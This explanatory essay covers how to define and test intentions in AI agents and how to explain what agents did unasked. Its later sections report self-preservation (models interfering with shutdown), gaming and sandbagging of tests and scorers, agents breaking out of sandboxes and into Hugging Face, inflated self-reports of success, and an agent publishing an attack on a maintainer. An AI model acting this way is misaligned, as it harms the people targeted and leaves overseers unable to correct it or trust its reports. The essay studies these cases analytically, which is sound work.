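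Suppose the robot could reach the flat equally quickly by the lift or the stairs. Its goal of delivering the parcel allows either route, but an intention to take the lift settles the choice. The robot should then turn down any other job that would require it to be on the stairs when it plans to be in the lift.

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several roles that Bratman gave to intentions. An agent that intends something has to work out how to achieve it, and keeps track of whether its attempts succeed. But it need not intend all the side effects it expects. Suppose a robot rings a doorbell to bring someone to the door of a house where a baby is sleeping. If nobody comes, the robot should ring again or telephone. If the baby sleeps through the bell, the robot does nothing about it, and it could switch to a quieter chime without giving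 up anything it had settled on. By this standard, the robot doesn't intend to wake the baby, even if it is certain the bell will.

### Calculating what the robot intends

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn the difference between an aim and a side effect into a calculation. Roughly, an agent that performs an act intends an outcome if it would not have performed the act had the act made no difference to that outcome. More exactly, let a be the act, O the things it may have been meant to affect, and REF(a) a set of alternative acts. The agent intends to affect O if

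EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O as a would have made it)

where a′ ranges over the alternatives in REF(a). EU is expected utility, calculated from the agent's own beliefs and preferences. On the right-hand side, the agent does something else, but everything in O turns out as if it had done a. If that is at least as good for the agent, it has no reason left to do a. The set O must also be minimal, which means that no smaller part of it would pass the test.

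Suppose that getting the door open is worth 10 to the robot, waking the baby is worth −2 and the effort of ringing is worth −1. Ringing is then worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, and staying silent is worth 0. The table shows what staying silent would be worth if various things happened anyway.

| What happens even if the robot stays silent | Value of staying silent | At least as good as ringing (7)? |
|---|---|---|
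| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The door opens | 10 | Yes |
| The baby wakes | −2 | No |
| The door opens and the baby wakes | 8 | Yes |

So the robot intends to get the door open. The last row also passes, but only because it includes the door, so the minimality rule excludes the baby.

If the father is instead wearing headphones and comes out only because he sees the light on the baby monitor, the robot does intend to wake the baby, because waking the baby is its means of getting the door open. If the baby woke anyway, the father would come to the door, and staying silent would be worth 10 − 2 = 8.

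An agent may also have several reasons for acting, none sufficient alone. Suppose the 10 points consist of 5 for delivering one parcel and 5 for collecting another. If only the delivery happened anyway, silence would be worth 5, which is less than 7. If both happened anyway, silence would be worth 10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal set that passes the test, so the robot intends both.

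The result depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. Suppose the robot could have telephoned instead, but the delay would have reduced the value of doing so from 10 to 6. If telephoning is the only alternative, guaranteeing that the door opens leaves its value at 6, still worse than ringing, but removing the delay raises it to 10. On this comparison, the robot intends only to save time. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own example, a man takes a job that will impress his girlfriend. He intends to earn money if the alternative is no job, but not if it is another job with the same pay.

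The choice of variables also affects what counts as intended. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has one variable for both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model.

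Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition so that it applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An agent with policy π intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with Y as under π in W]

and no smaller Y or W would do. Here ΣU is the agent's total utility, and E is its average under each policy.

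Suppose that on one day in ten the father is already leaving when the robot arrives. On those days the robot doesn't intend the door to open, because he would open it whether or not the robot rang. Ward and colleagues object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition allows an agent to intend outcomes it cannot influence, because the definition picks out the best outcome the agent considers possible. On the other days, the robot intends to get the door open but not to wake the baby under both definitions.

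### Testing GPT-4 for intentions

An observer seldom knows a system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a test based on behaviour. Let M be the original situation, M′ the same situation with some outcome guaranteed, and Γ(M) the policy that the system follows in M. Apart from the minimality conditions, the system behaves as if it intended the outcome when

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′)

If the robot doesn't ring the bell when the father is already at the door, but still rings it when the baby is already awake, the verdict on the robot is the same as before.

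Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their main definition for a system that does what is best in every changed situation and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Other systems can pass too easily. A street lamp with a light sensor would count as intending to light the street, because it stays off if something else lights the street. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems may count as having intentions under the test. They also claim to capture commitment, since a policy covers the agent's future decisions. But the lamp's policy covers its future too, and the lamp never settles on anything in Bratman's sense. The test is better at identifying the purpose of an act than at identifying commitment.

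They applied it to the CoinRun networks and concluded that the original network did not intend to get the coin, but that a network trained with coins in varied places did.

The researchers then tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help. In another trial, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". When they added to the instructions that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first, then "banana".

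One of their trials shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal means GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The same doubt applies to the other trials, because an added sentence can change an answer for reasons other than guaranteeing an outcome. Each trial was also a single demonstration, so the results do not show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way.

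*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for agents that learn by methods such as reinforcement learning, making intention a matter of degree.

### Whether an agent's plan means anything

The strongest candidate for an intention in a language-model agent is probably a plan that the agent writes down and follows for several days. Suppose a cricket club asks an agent to equip its junior team. On Monday the agent writes a file with three steps, which it reads at the start of every run: order twelve bats, book a pitch for Saturday and invite the parents.

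Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) would deny that the agent means anything by these words. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have meaning only through certain intentions of the speaker, which language models cannot have. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally assume she means that kind of bat. What she said still seems false, so its meaning must depend on what she intended.

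Such an intention need not be conscious, but Sita's concept of the animal must explain why she used the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model explains its words in this way. The model receives text as numerical codes, the code for "bat" is the same for both meanings, and training teaches the model only which codes tend to follow which. If the model has any intention, they say, it is to predict the next piece of text, and any meaning in the result comes from the people who interpret it.

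Others reply that speakers can borrow a word's meaning from their community. Somebody whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still use his name to refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing also requires an intention. As the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out, a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

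The argument from codes is weak, because the code for "bat" is the same in every sentence only when the word enters the network. Each layer then combines it with information from the surrounding words, so the internal signals for "bat" can differ between a sentence about cricket and one about caves.

The club's agent also does more than produce text. If the supplier sends twelve plastic Halloween bats, and the agent returns them and orders again, something in the agent seems to distinguish the two kinds of bat and to explain both the order and the return. This comes close to how Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an unconscious intention, as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. They could answer that the agent only produced a likely continuation of a text about a wrong delivery. Researchers could test this by changing the signals in the agent that distinguish the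 two meanings and seeing whether it then kept the plastic bats.

Their argument is also about intentions to communicate. A dog can intend to dig up a bone without meaning anything by a word, so an agent whose plan was meaningless might still intend to get the bats.

### Whether sampling can lead to commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models don't make commitments. Someone who makes a promise regards it as her own, can recognise that she has broken it, and can defend or disown what she did. Keshet argues that picking each piece of text at random makes a language model's output unpredictable but doesn't make the model its author. He extends this to models that reason at length, which may write several answers and select the most frequent without endorsing it as their own conclusion. Such a model may also defend keeping promises in one context and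 breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two.

A random draw is not a commitment, as Keshet says, but it can begin one. A person may toss a coin to choose between two equally good pitches and then be committed to the result, which is the kind of choice Bratman had in mind. An agent that chose between the pitches at random each day would choose the same one five days running with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. An agent that chose at random on Monday, wrote the result in its plan and followed the plan with probability 0.98 on each of the next four days would keep to its choice throughout with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%.

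Consistency could be just a habit, so Bratman's account suggests further tests. If a slightly cheaper pitch becomes available on Wednesday, the agent should normally keep its booking, but reconsider if its booked pitch floods. Its invitations should name the pitch it has booked. Anscombe's comparison of two lists, which Thompson describes, provides another test. A shopper whose list doesn't match his basket changes the basket's contents, while a detective following him and recording his purchases changes the list. If the club's agent finds on Friday that it never booked the pitch, it should book one. If it instead deletes the line about the booking from the file, it is treating the plan as a record of events.

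An agent that passed these tests would have commitments in Bratman's sense. Keshet could still object that the plan is not the agent's own, because the agent would follow a plan written by another agent just as readily. But a person with severe memory loss who relies on a notebook might also follow a forged page. Keshet's deeper objection is that a model's states have only derived intentionality and mean nothing to the model itself, and a plan file would not change that. His main concern is moral responsibility, and his conclusion is more plausible there, because an agent may keep to its booking all week without being able to answer for it.

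He also describes training as predicting existing text, without sampling. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models sample their own outputs.

### Legal responsibility without intentions

Courts have to decide who pays for harm even if nobody can say whether a program intended it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) takes one legal definition of intent from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. This definition closely matches Taylor's account of purpose, since it also requires a desire for the outcome and a belief that the act might bring it about. The robot doesn't want the baby to wake, so it doesn't meet this definition. But the law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that were extremely likely. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance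 on it and obliquely intends the deaths of those on board. If the bell almost always wakes the baby, the robot might meet this wider standard.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that liability should not depend on what a program actually intends. They think that current programs lack intentions in the human sense, and worry that people could escape liability by using them wherever the law requires proof of intent. They propose that, where necessary, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Otherwise, it should judge the people responsible by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care.

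In the robot's case, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would have given the robot a quieter chime or a way to read a note on the door. If the law did require an intention, and the waking was foreseeable, the court would presume an intention to wake the baby, even though there was none under the formal definitions. The presumption exists to assign liability, so it can be useful even if it is false.

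The law sometimes requires proof of a person's state of mind, partly to protect her liberty. For instance, the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* that prosecutors of online threats must show that the speaker understood that the words were threatening, because fear of prosecution might otherwise deter people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

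Ayres and Balkin's proposal leaves duties for everyone involved in making and using a program. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, its designers may be liable if they were careless in choosing the training data, testing the model or filtering its output. A company that offers the model to others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. A company that replaces a human employee with a program should owe its customers the same care as before. Human intentions still count. A user who prompts a model to get defamatory material about a public figure, and publishes the result, acts with what American law calls actual malice. In copyright law, wilful infringement can lead to damages of up to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin hold that a language model cannot infringe wilfully, so they would ask whether the people who designed and used it acted reasonably.

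Others want the law to take a program's apparent intentions into account. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally than if they cause it by negligence or accident. The distinction could matter for the robot. A quieter bell solves the problem if the robot wakes the baby by accident, but a robot that wakes the baby to bring out a father in headphones may respond to the quieter bell by ringing for longer, which makes it the more dangerous product. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

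All of these proposals depend on there being someone to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position, so a court could decide how careful the robot's operator should have been and still be unable to find the operator.

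## Explaining what an agent did unasked

When an agent does something nobody asked for, people usually explain it by naming a motive. In the four cases below, people have said that agents wanted to be kind, take revenge, survive or cheat on a test. Each case has competing explanations, which lead to different conclusions about what the agent will do next and who should answer for what it did.

### Five explanations and how to separate them

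An investigator should first find out what triggered the run, which instructions applied, what the agent had been told about its own character, and what it did when circumstances changed. If a person ordered the act, the order explains most of it. Otherwise, five explanations cover most cases.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What to change as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | The act serves the wording of an instruction | Reword the instruction |
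| Assigned persona | The act suits the character, even if it doesn't help with the task | Replace the description of the character and keep the task |
| Pursuit of a test score | The act raises the score, even if it defeats the purpose of the task | Make the score and the task come apart |
| Confusion | The act stops once the misunderstanding is gone | Correct the misunderstanding without adding an order |
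| Goal acquired in training | The act recurs under different instructions and personas, and the agent finds another way if something blocks it | Vary the instructions and the persona, and add an obstacle |

Suppose the owner of the inbox assistant learns that its maker's general instructions include the line "deal with routine requests". She could delete the line and run the assistant fifty times on the same mail. If the number of runs that produce a draft falls from 45 to 3, the line explains most of the drafts. If it falls only to 40, she should look for another main cause. She would learn little from a single rerun, because the model's output is partly random.

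Evidence helps only to the extent that it is more probable under one explanation than under another. For two explanations H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The polite tone of the draft is about equally probable under all five explanations, so the last ratio is close to 1 and the tone doesn't help distinguish between them. More than one explanation can be true at once. A persona may affect how an agent carries out an instruction, and training affects how the agent responds to both the persona and the instruction.

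Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text is useful evidence, but a model can write a reason that had no effect on what it did. A stated reason deserves more weight when it predicts something that rival explanations don't, such as which of two opportunities the agent will pass up.

### Thank-you emails from AI Village

AI Village is an experiment in which the nonprofit Sage gives a group of language-model agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal, and publishes what they do. On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, to thank him for decades of work. Pike replied publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop" to a similar email.

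Nobody had told the agents to email either man, but AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message that set their goal three days earlier. They were to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if they got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

The instruction explains why the agents did favours for strangers, and why they did so many, but not how they counted them. In Willison (2025), *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the log shows the agent declaring "Act #3" complete once its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 messages. It had checked that the email had gone out, but not whether Pike liked it. By then another agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had counted 157 acts, although AI Digest mentions only one clearly grateful reply, about a chair-caning business. An agent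 that aimed to please people should have tried something else after three days of almost no response. The agents behaved more as if they were pursuing a score that they had made easier to earn. A language model wrote AI Digest's summary of the week, so its details may be wrong, but the log supports the point about counting.

Training may also have contributed. Claude agents in the same experiment had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, while working on other goals. Congdon suggests that Claude seems to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. A more general tendency to email strangers whenever a task involves other people would fit both episodes and be more useful for predicting future emails.

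The agents' behaviour after the complaints suggests that they were not just in the habit of emailing. The organisers of AI Village generally avoid intervening, because they want to see what the agents do alone, but they told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software projects. When the organisers ruled that out too, the agents wrote a guide to kindness that respects consent and built a web form where people could ask for help. They kept looking for ways to do what the week's message had asked, so their goal probably came from that message. To test whether the agents were trying to follow the instruction or to raise their own count of acts, the organisers could repeat the week with a program that counts an act only when the recipient has replied with thanks.

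### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, according to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). According to a passage from the post quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, Shambaugh rejected the improvement because he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

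The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had set up an OpenClaw agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to schedule its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared.

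These standing instructions explain why the agent had a blog and why it replied without anyone checking, but they include nothing about attacking anyone. The persona is a more plausible cause of the attack. The file that described the agent's character called it a scientific programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to push back if people tried to intimidate it. But the file also included an instruction not to be an "asshole", so the persona didn't clearly call for an attack either. If the persona was the cause, the grievance belonged to a character that the network was playing, and the same network with a different file might have replied to Shambaugh politely.

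The persona's authorship is also uncertain. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh, who writes The Shamblog, thinks the operator supplied some lines and the agent added others. A persona partly written by the agent is hard to place in the table. The operator assigned the first version, but later versions may reflect the model's training and what the agent had read online, including on Moltbook.

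Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity, described on The Shamblog, with the attack about eight hours in. This makes the third possibility unlikely but does little to distinguish between the first two, because an agent would keep the same hours if its operator had sent it one hostile instruction. The agent's later published apology and the absence of other attacks are weak evidence against an operator who wanted to cause trouble.

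The operator's statement is weak evidence. It includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably a slip for "did not". A complete log of the operator's messages would be much more informative. Suppose the log contained no order to attack, and that the probability of this was 1 if the agent had acted alone but only 0.1 if the operator had directed it, perhaps by some other route. Shambaugh's odds of 75 to 20 that the agent acted alone, or 3.75 to 1, would then become 37.5 to 1.

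Even that wouldn't separate the persona from a goal acquired in training. To do that, someone would have to give the same agent the same rejection many times, with and without the combative lines. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which one to test.

### Models that interfered with being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported that some OpenAI models had interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down while working through simple tasks, even though their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. In 100 runs each, Codex-mini interfered in 12, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. All three interfered more often without that instruction.

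Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that conflicting instructions explain this behavior more simply than an urge to survive. The models had received instructions to finish the tasks and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the rate of interference fell to zero.

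A fall to zero interference is stronger evidence of a real change for some models than for others. If Codex-mini still interfered in 12% of runs, 100 runs with no interference would occur only about three times in a million. If o4-mini still interfered in 1% of runs, the same result would occur 37% of the time.

The models could have been confused about which instruction mattered more, or they could have had a weak goal of staying on and given way to a firmer order. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the clearer wording both removed an ambiguity and strengthened an instruction.

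Palisade's researchers later tested more models. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, reports that some, including Grok 4, still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. Clearer and more emphatic instructions affected the rate, and so did wording that suggested self-preservation. The effect of the self-preservation wording may come from a goal, but such wording may also make the model play a character who wants to survive. The models were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their general instructions. Confusion about priorities doesn't easily explain this, since developers usually train models to give those instructions more weight.

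Researchers have gone further in working out how to test for confusion in a similar dispute, over "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. In one experiment, models took an arithmetic test after reading that any model scoring above 50% would not be released and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. They may have wanted to be released or to keep their abilities, or they may have thought the user wanted them to fail.

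*Why did my model do that* describes attempts to remove the misunderstanding without telling the models to do their best. One version deleted or rearranged the passages that had confused R1, and another added a note showing that the developers had meant to hide the threshold from the model. Each change eliminated the sandbagging, and the paper concludes that ambiguity fully explained it.

Bronson Schoen, who had worked on an earlier study of o3, objected that confusion could not explain the whole pattern. In that study, o3 did badly when a high score threatened its release or its abilities, but not when the score had unrelated consequences. This held across several wordings of the request, some of which didn't mention release, with 200 runs of each. The researchers accepted that these results answered one of their objections and withdrew their claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour,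 though they were still confident in that explanation for R1.

Schoen argued more broadly that, for almost any misbehaviour, somebody can find a change to the instructions that makes it disappear, so its disappearance doesn't prove that the model was confused. The researchers replied that they had worked out their changes on R1 and then applied them to o3 once, without searching for a version that gave the desired result. That is a good safeguard. An investigator should choose the change beforehand and also test what would stay the same under each explanation.

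### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many agents on computer security tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI initially reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them.

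OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers.

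This judgement rests partly on what the agents wrote, but it also fits what they did. The most common reason they gave for joining was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it, according to Greenblatt's short summary (2026). Within about four hours of starting to cooperate, they had a general way to produce the expected answers. They could have stopped there if the answers had been their only aim, but they carried on for days because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An observer can explain those extra days only by attributing to the agents both the goal of a passing score and a false belief about how to get one.

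Many of the tasks were impossible, which helps to show whether an agent was following its instructions or pursuing a passing score. An agent that was only following its instructions could have reported that the task couldn't be done, but one pursuing a passing score would have had to cheat. Most of the agents that took part in the exchange had impossible tasks.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents apparently understood what they were allowed to do, although they were mistaken about the scorer. This differs from the shutdown tests, where the instructions conflicted.

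A persona might still have contributed, since a task about breaking into software might bring out a lawless character. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argues against this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI had reported that an agent also broke out of its test environment during a biology task that was impossible because a tool was missing. Cotra thinks this suggests that the task being impossible mattered more than its subject. The investigators couldn't test this by varying the tasks, because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved.

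Nobody was rewarding the agents, because this was a test rather than training. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, asked why they would care about the score. She answered that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless as a product, so developers would keep training until they had one that also tried hard elsewhere. On this account, pursuing a score was itself a goal the agents acquired in training, so the two explanations overlap. Cotra added that, according to OpenAI's report, some training runs had reinforced parts of the behaviour, including attacks on infrastructure and attempts to break out of the test environment. But she thought training could not have directly reinforced the whole plan, because the agents had not attacked Hugging Face in training.

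Some agents also gave up their own chance of a good score in order to get information for the others. One expected the scorer to fail it anyway and reasoned that its own utility "may be already near zero". Another refused to take such a risk when it saw little to gain. The agents seem to have cared about their own scores, although some also gave weight to the group's success. They seldom tried to deceive people and hardly mentioned them, so a lasting goal of escaping human control is a poor explanation of this incident.

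The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days in total. Their data included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read it. One of those systems was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Cotra said they saw no sign of it hiding anything, but that their method would not have caught it if it had.

### The comparison with ape-language research

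Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warned in 2025 that researchers were too quick to find motives of this kind. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, examines studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

The apes' trainers reported that a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, which some took for a new compound word. But there was both water and a bird in front of her, so she may have named one after the other. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied video recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teacher had just made, so what had looked like conversation came partly from the teacher.

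Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, attributes human traits too readily and lacks a clear theory of what scheming is. Their recommendations include comparing the suspicious behaviour with proper control conditions. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme.

Their criticism applies well to an explanation based on one transcript. In the shutdown tests, for example, the first results seemed to reveal a motive, but a control with clearer instructions cast doubt on it. Checking the prompt for the cause of an agent's behaviour is much like checking Terrace's recordings for cues from the teacher's hands.

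Researchers on scheming can reply that they now run such controls. Schoen said his group had spent most of its time on one study collecting evidence that the model was not just confused. He also worries about the opposite error, in which people accept "the model is confused" by default because it is an easy explanation. Researchers can also reply that software is much easier to study than a chimpanzee like Washoe, because they can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point and change one sentence.

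Cotra answers the charge of anthropomorphism differently in discussing the Hugging Face agents. She grants that their drives are in many ways alien, but argues that developers use reinforcement learning to make systems that pursue goals creatively, and that these agents made plans, backup plans and detailed guesses about the scorer. Nim's critics could explain his signs as copies of his teacher's, but simple copying doesn't explain a plan that went on for days and changed as the agents learned more.

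### How wording affects trust and blame

The verbs people use for software can imply a motive before anyone has looked for one. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", which treats a program as a speaker. They call seeing a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds. Several experiments have tested whether such wording changes what people think.

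The results on trust are mixed. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some of which used human terms and some of which avoided them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The kind of product seemed to matter more.

For *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn, Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues showed 2,165 participants answers from a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". The word "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a spoken voice led people to rate the information as more accurate overall.

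Wording has a clearer effect on blame for some readers. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Dawn Petersen and Amit Almor had people read about a "Dr. AI" that gave dangerous health advice. One version described the AI as an agent and the other as an instrument. Readers with little experience of AI held it more responsible when it was described as an agent, but experienced readers did not.

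An earlier experiment shows that blame can also shift from one person to another. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked how people divide responsibility for a picture made with AI. When the AI was described as an agent rather than a tool, people held the artist less responsible and the technologist who had built the system more responsible.

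These were all short judgements about invented or simulated cases. They show that wording can shift opinions, but not how much it would sway a court or an engineer reading the logs.

### Attributing too much and attributing too little

Attributing too much to an agent can obscure the responsibility of the people who run it. The matplotlib operator wrote that they did not know why MJ Rathbun had "decided" to publish the attack. Yet the operator had told the agent to answer people without asking, and left it running for six days afterwards. The agent's account also posted a comment arguing that an operator is less responsible for an agent than a boss is for an employee. People can also blame the wrong party. The AI Village emails were signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people get angry at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

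It can also lead to misplaced trust. AI Digest's summary of that week concludes that the agents "genuinely wanted to be kind". A reader who believes this might expect the agents to notice when a kindness is unwelcome, but they went on for days without noticing.

Attributing too little to a system makes it harder to predict what it will do when something blocks it. The organisers of the AI Village banned its agents from sending emails, but had to add a second ban within the hour because the agents were already pursuing the week's goal by other means. The first ban would have been enough if the agents had only had a habit of sending emails. Willison first thought that the organisers should have disabled the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a new one elsewhere.

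Patel admitted to a similar mistake on a larger scale. Before the Hugging Face investigation came out, he had doubted that AI systems would conspire to do well in what he called a "silly evaluation". The score looked trivial to him, so he didn't expect agents to take serious risks for it.

The two errors do different amounts of harm, depending on what the attribution is for. Freire and colleagues describe how Barrett uses the same kind of difference to explain why people see agents everywhere. Mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm.

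Horvitz's threshold for acting, p > c / (b + c), also applies here. Suppose a company is deciding whether to isolate an agent that may be pursuing its test score by any available means. If isolation prevents 20 units of harm when the suspicion is right and causes 1 when it is wrong, the company should isolate the agent once the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to excuse an operator because the agent acted on a goal of its own. If a correct excuse gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9, because it lets careless operators stay careless, the insurer should excuse the operator only if the probability is above 90%.

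A probability of 50% would therefore justify isolating the agent but not excusing its operator. The MJ Rathbun case is similar. Shambaugh thinks the agent most likely wrote the attack without being told to, but he still wants the law to make operators liable for what their agents do.
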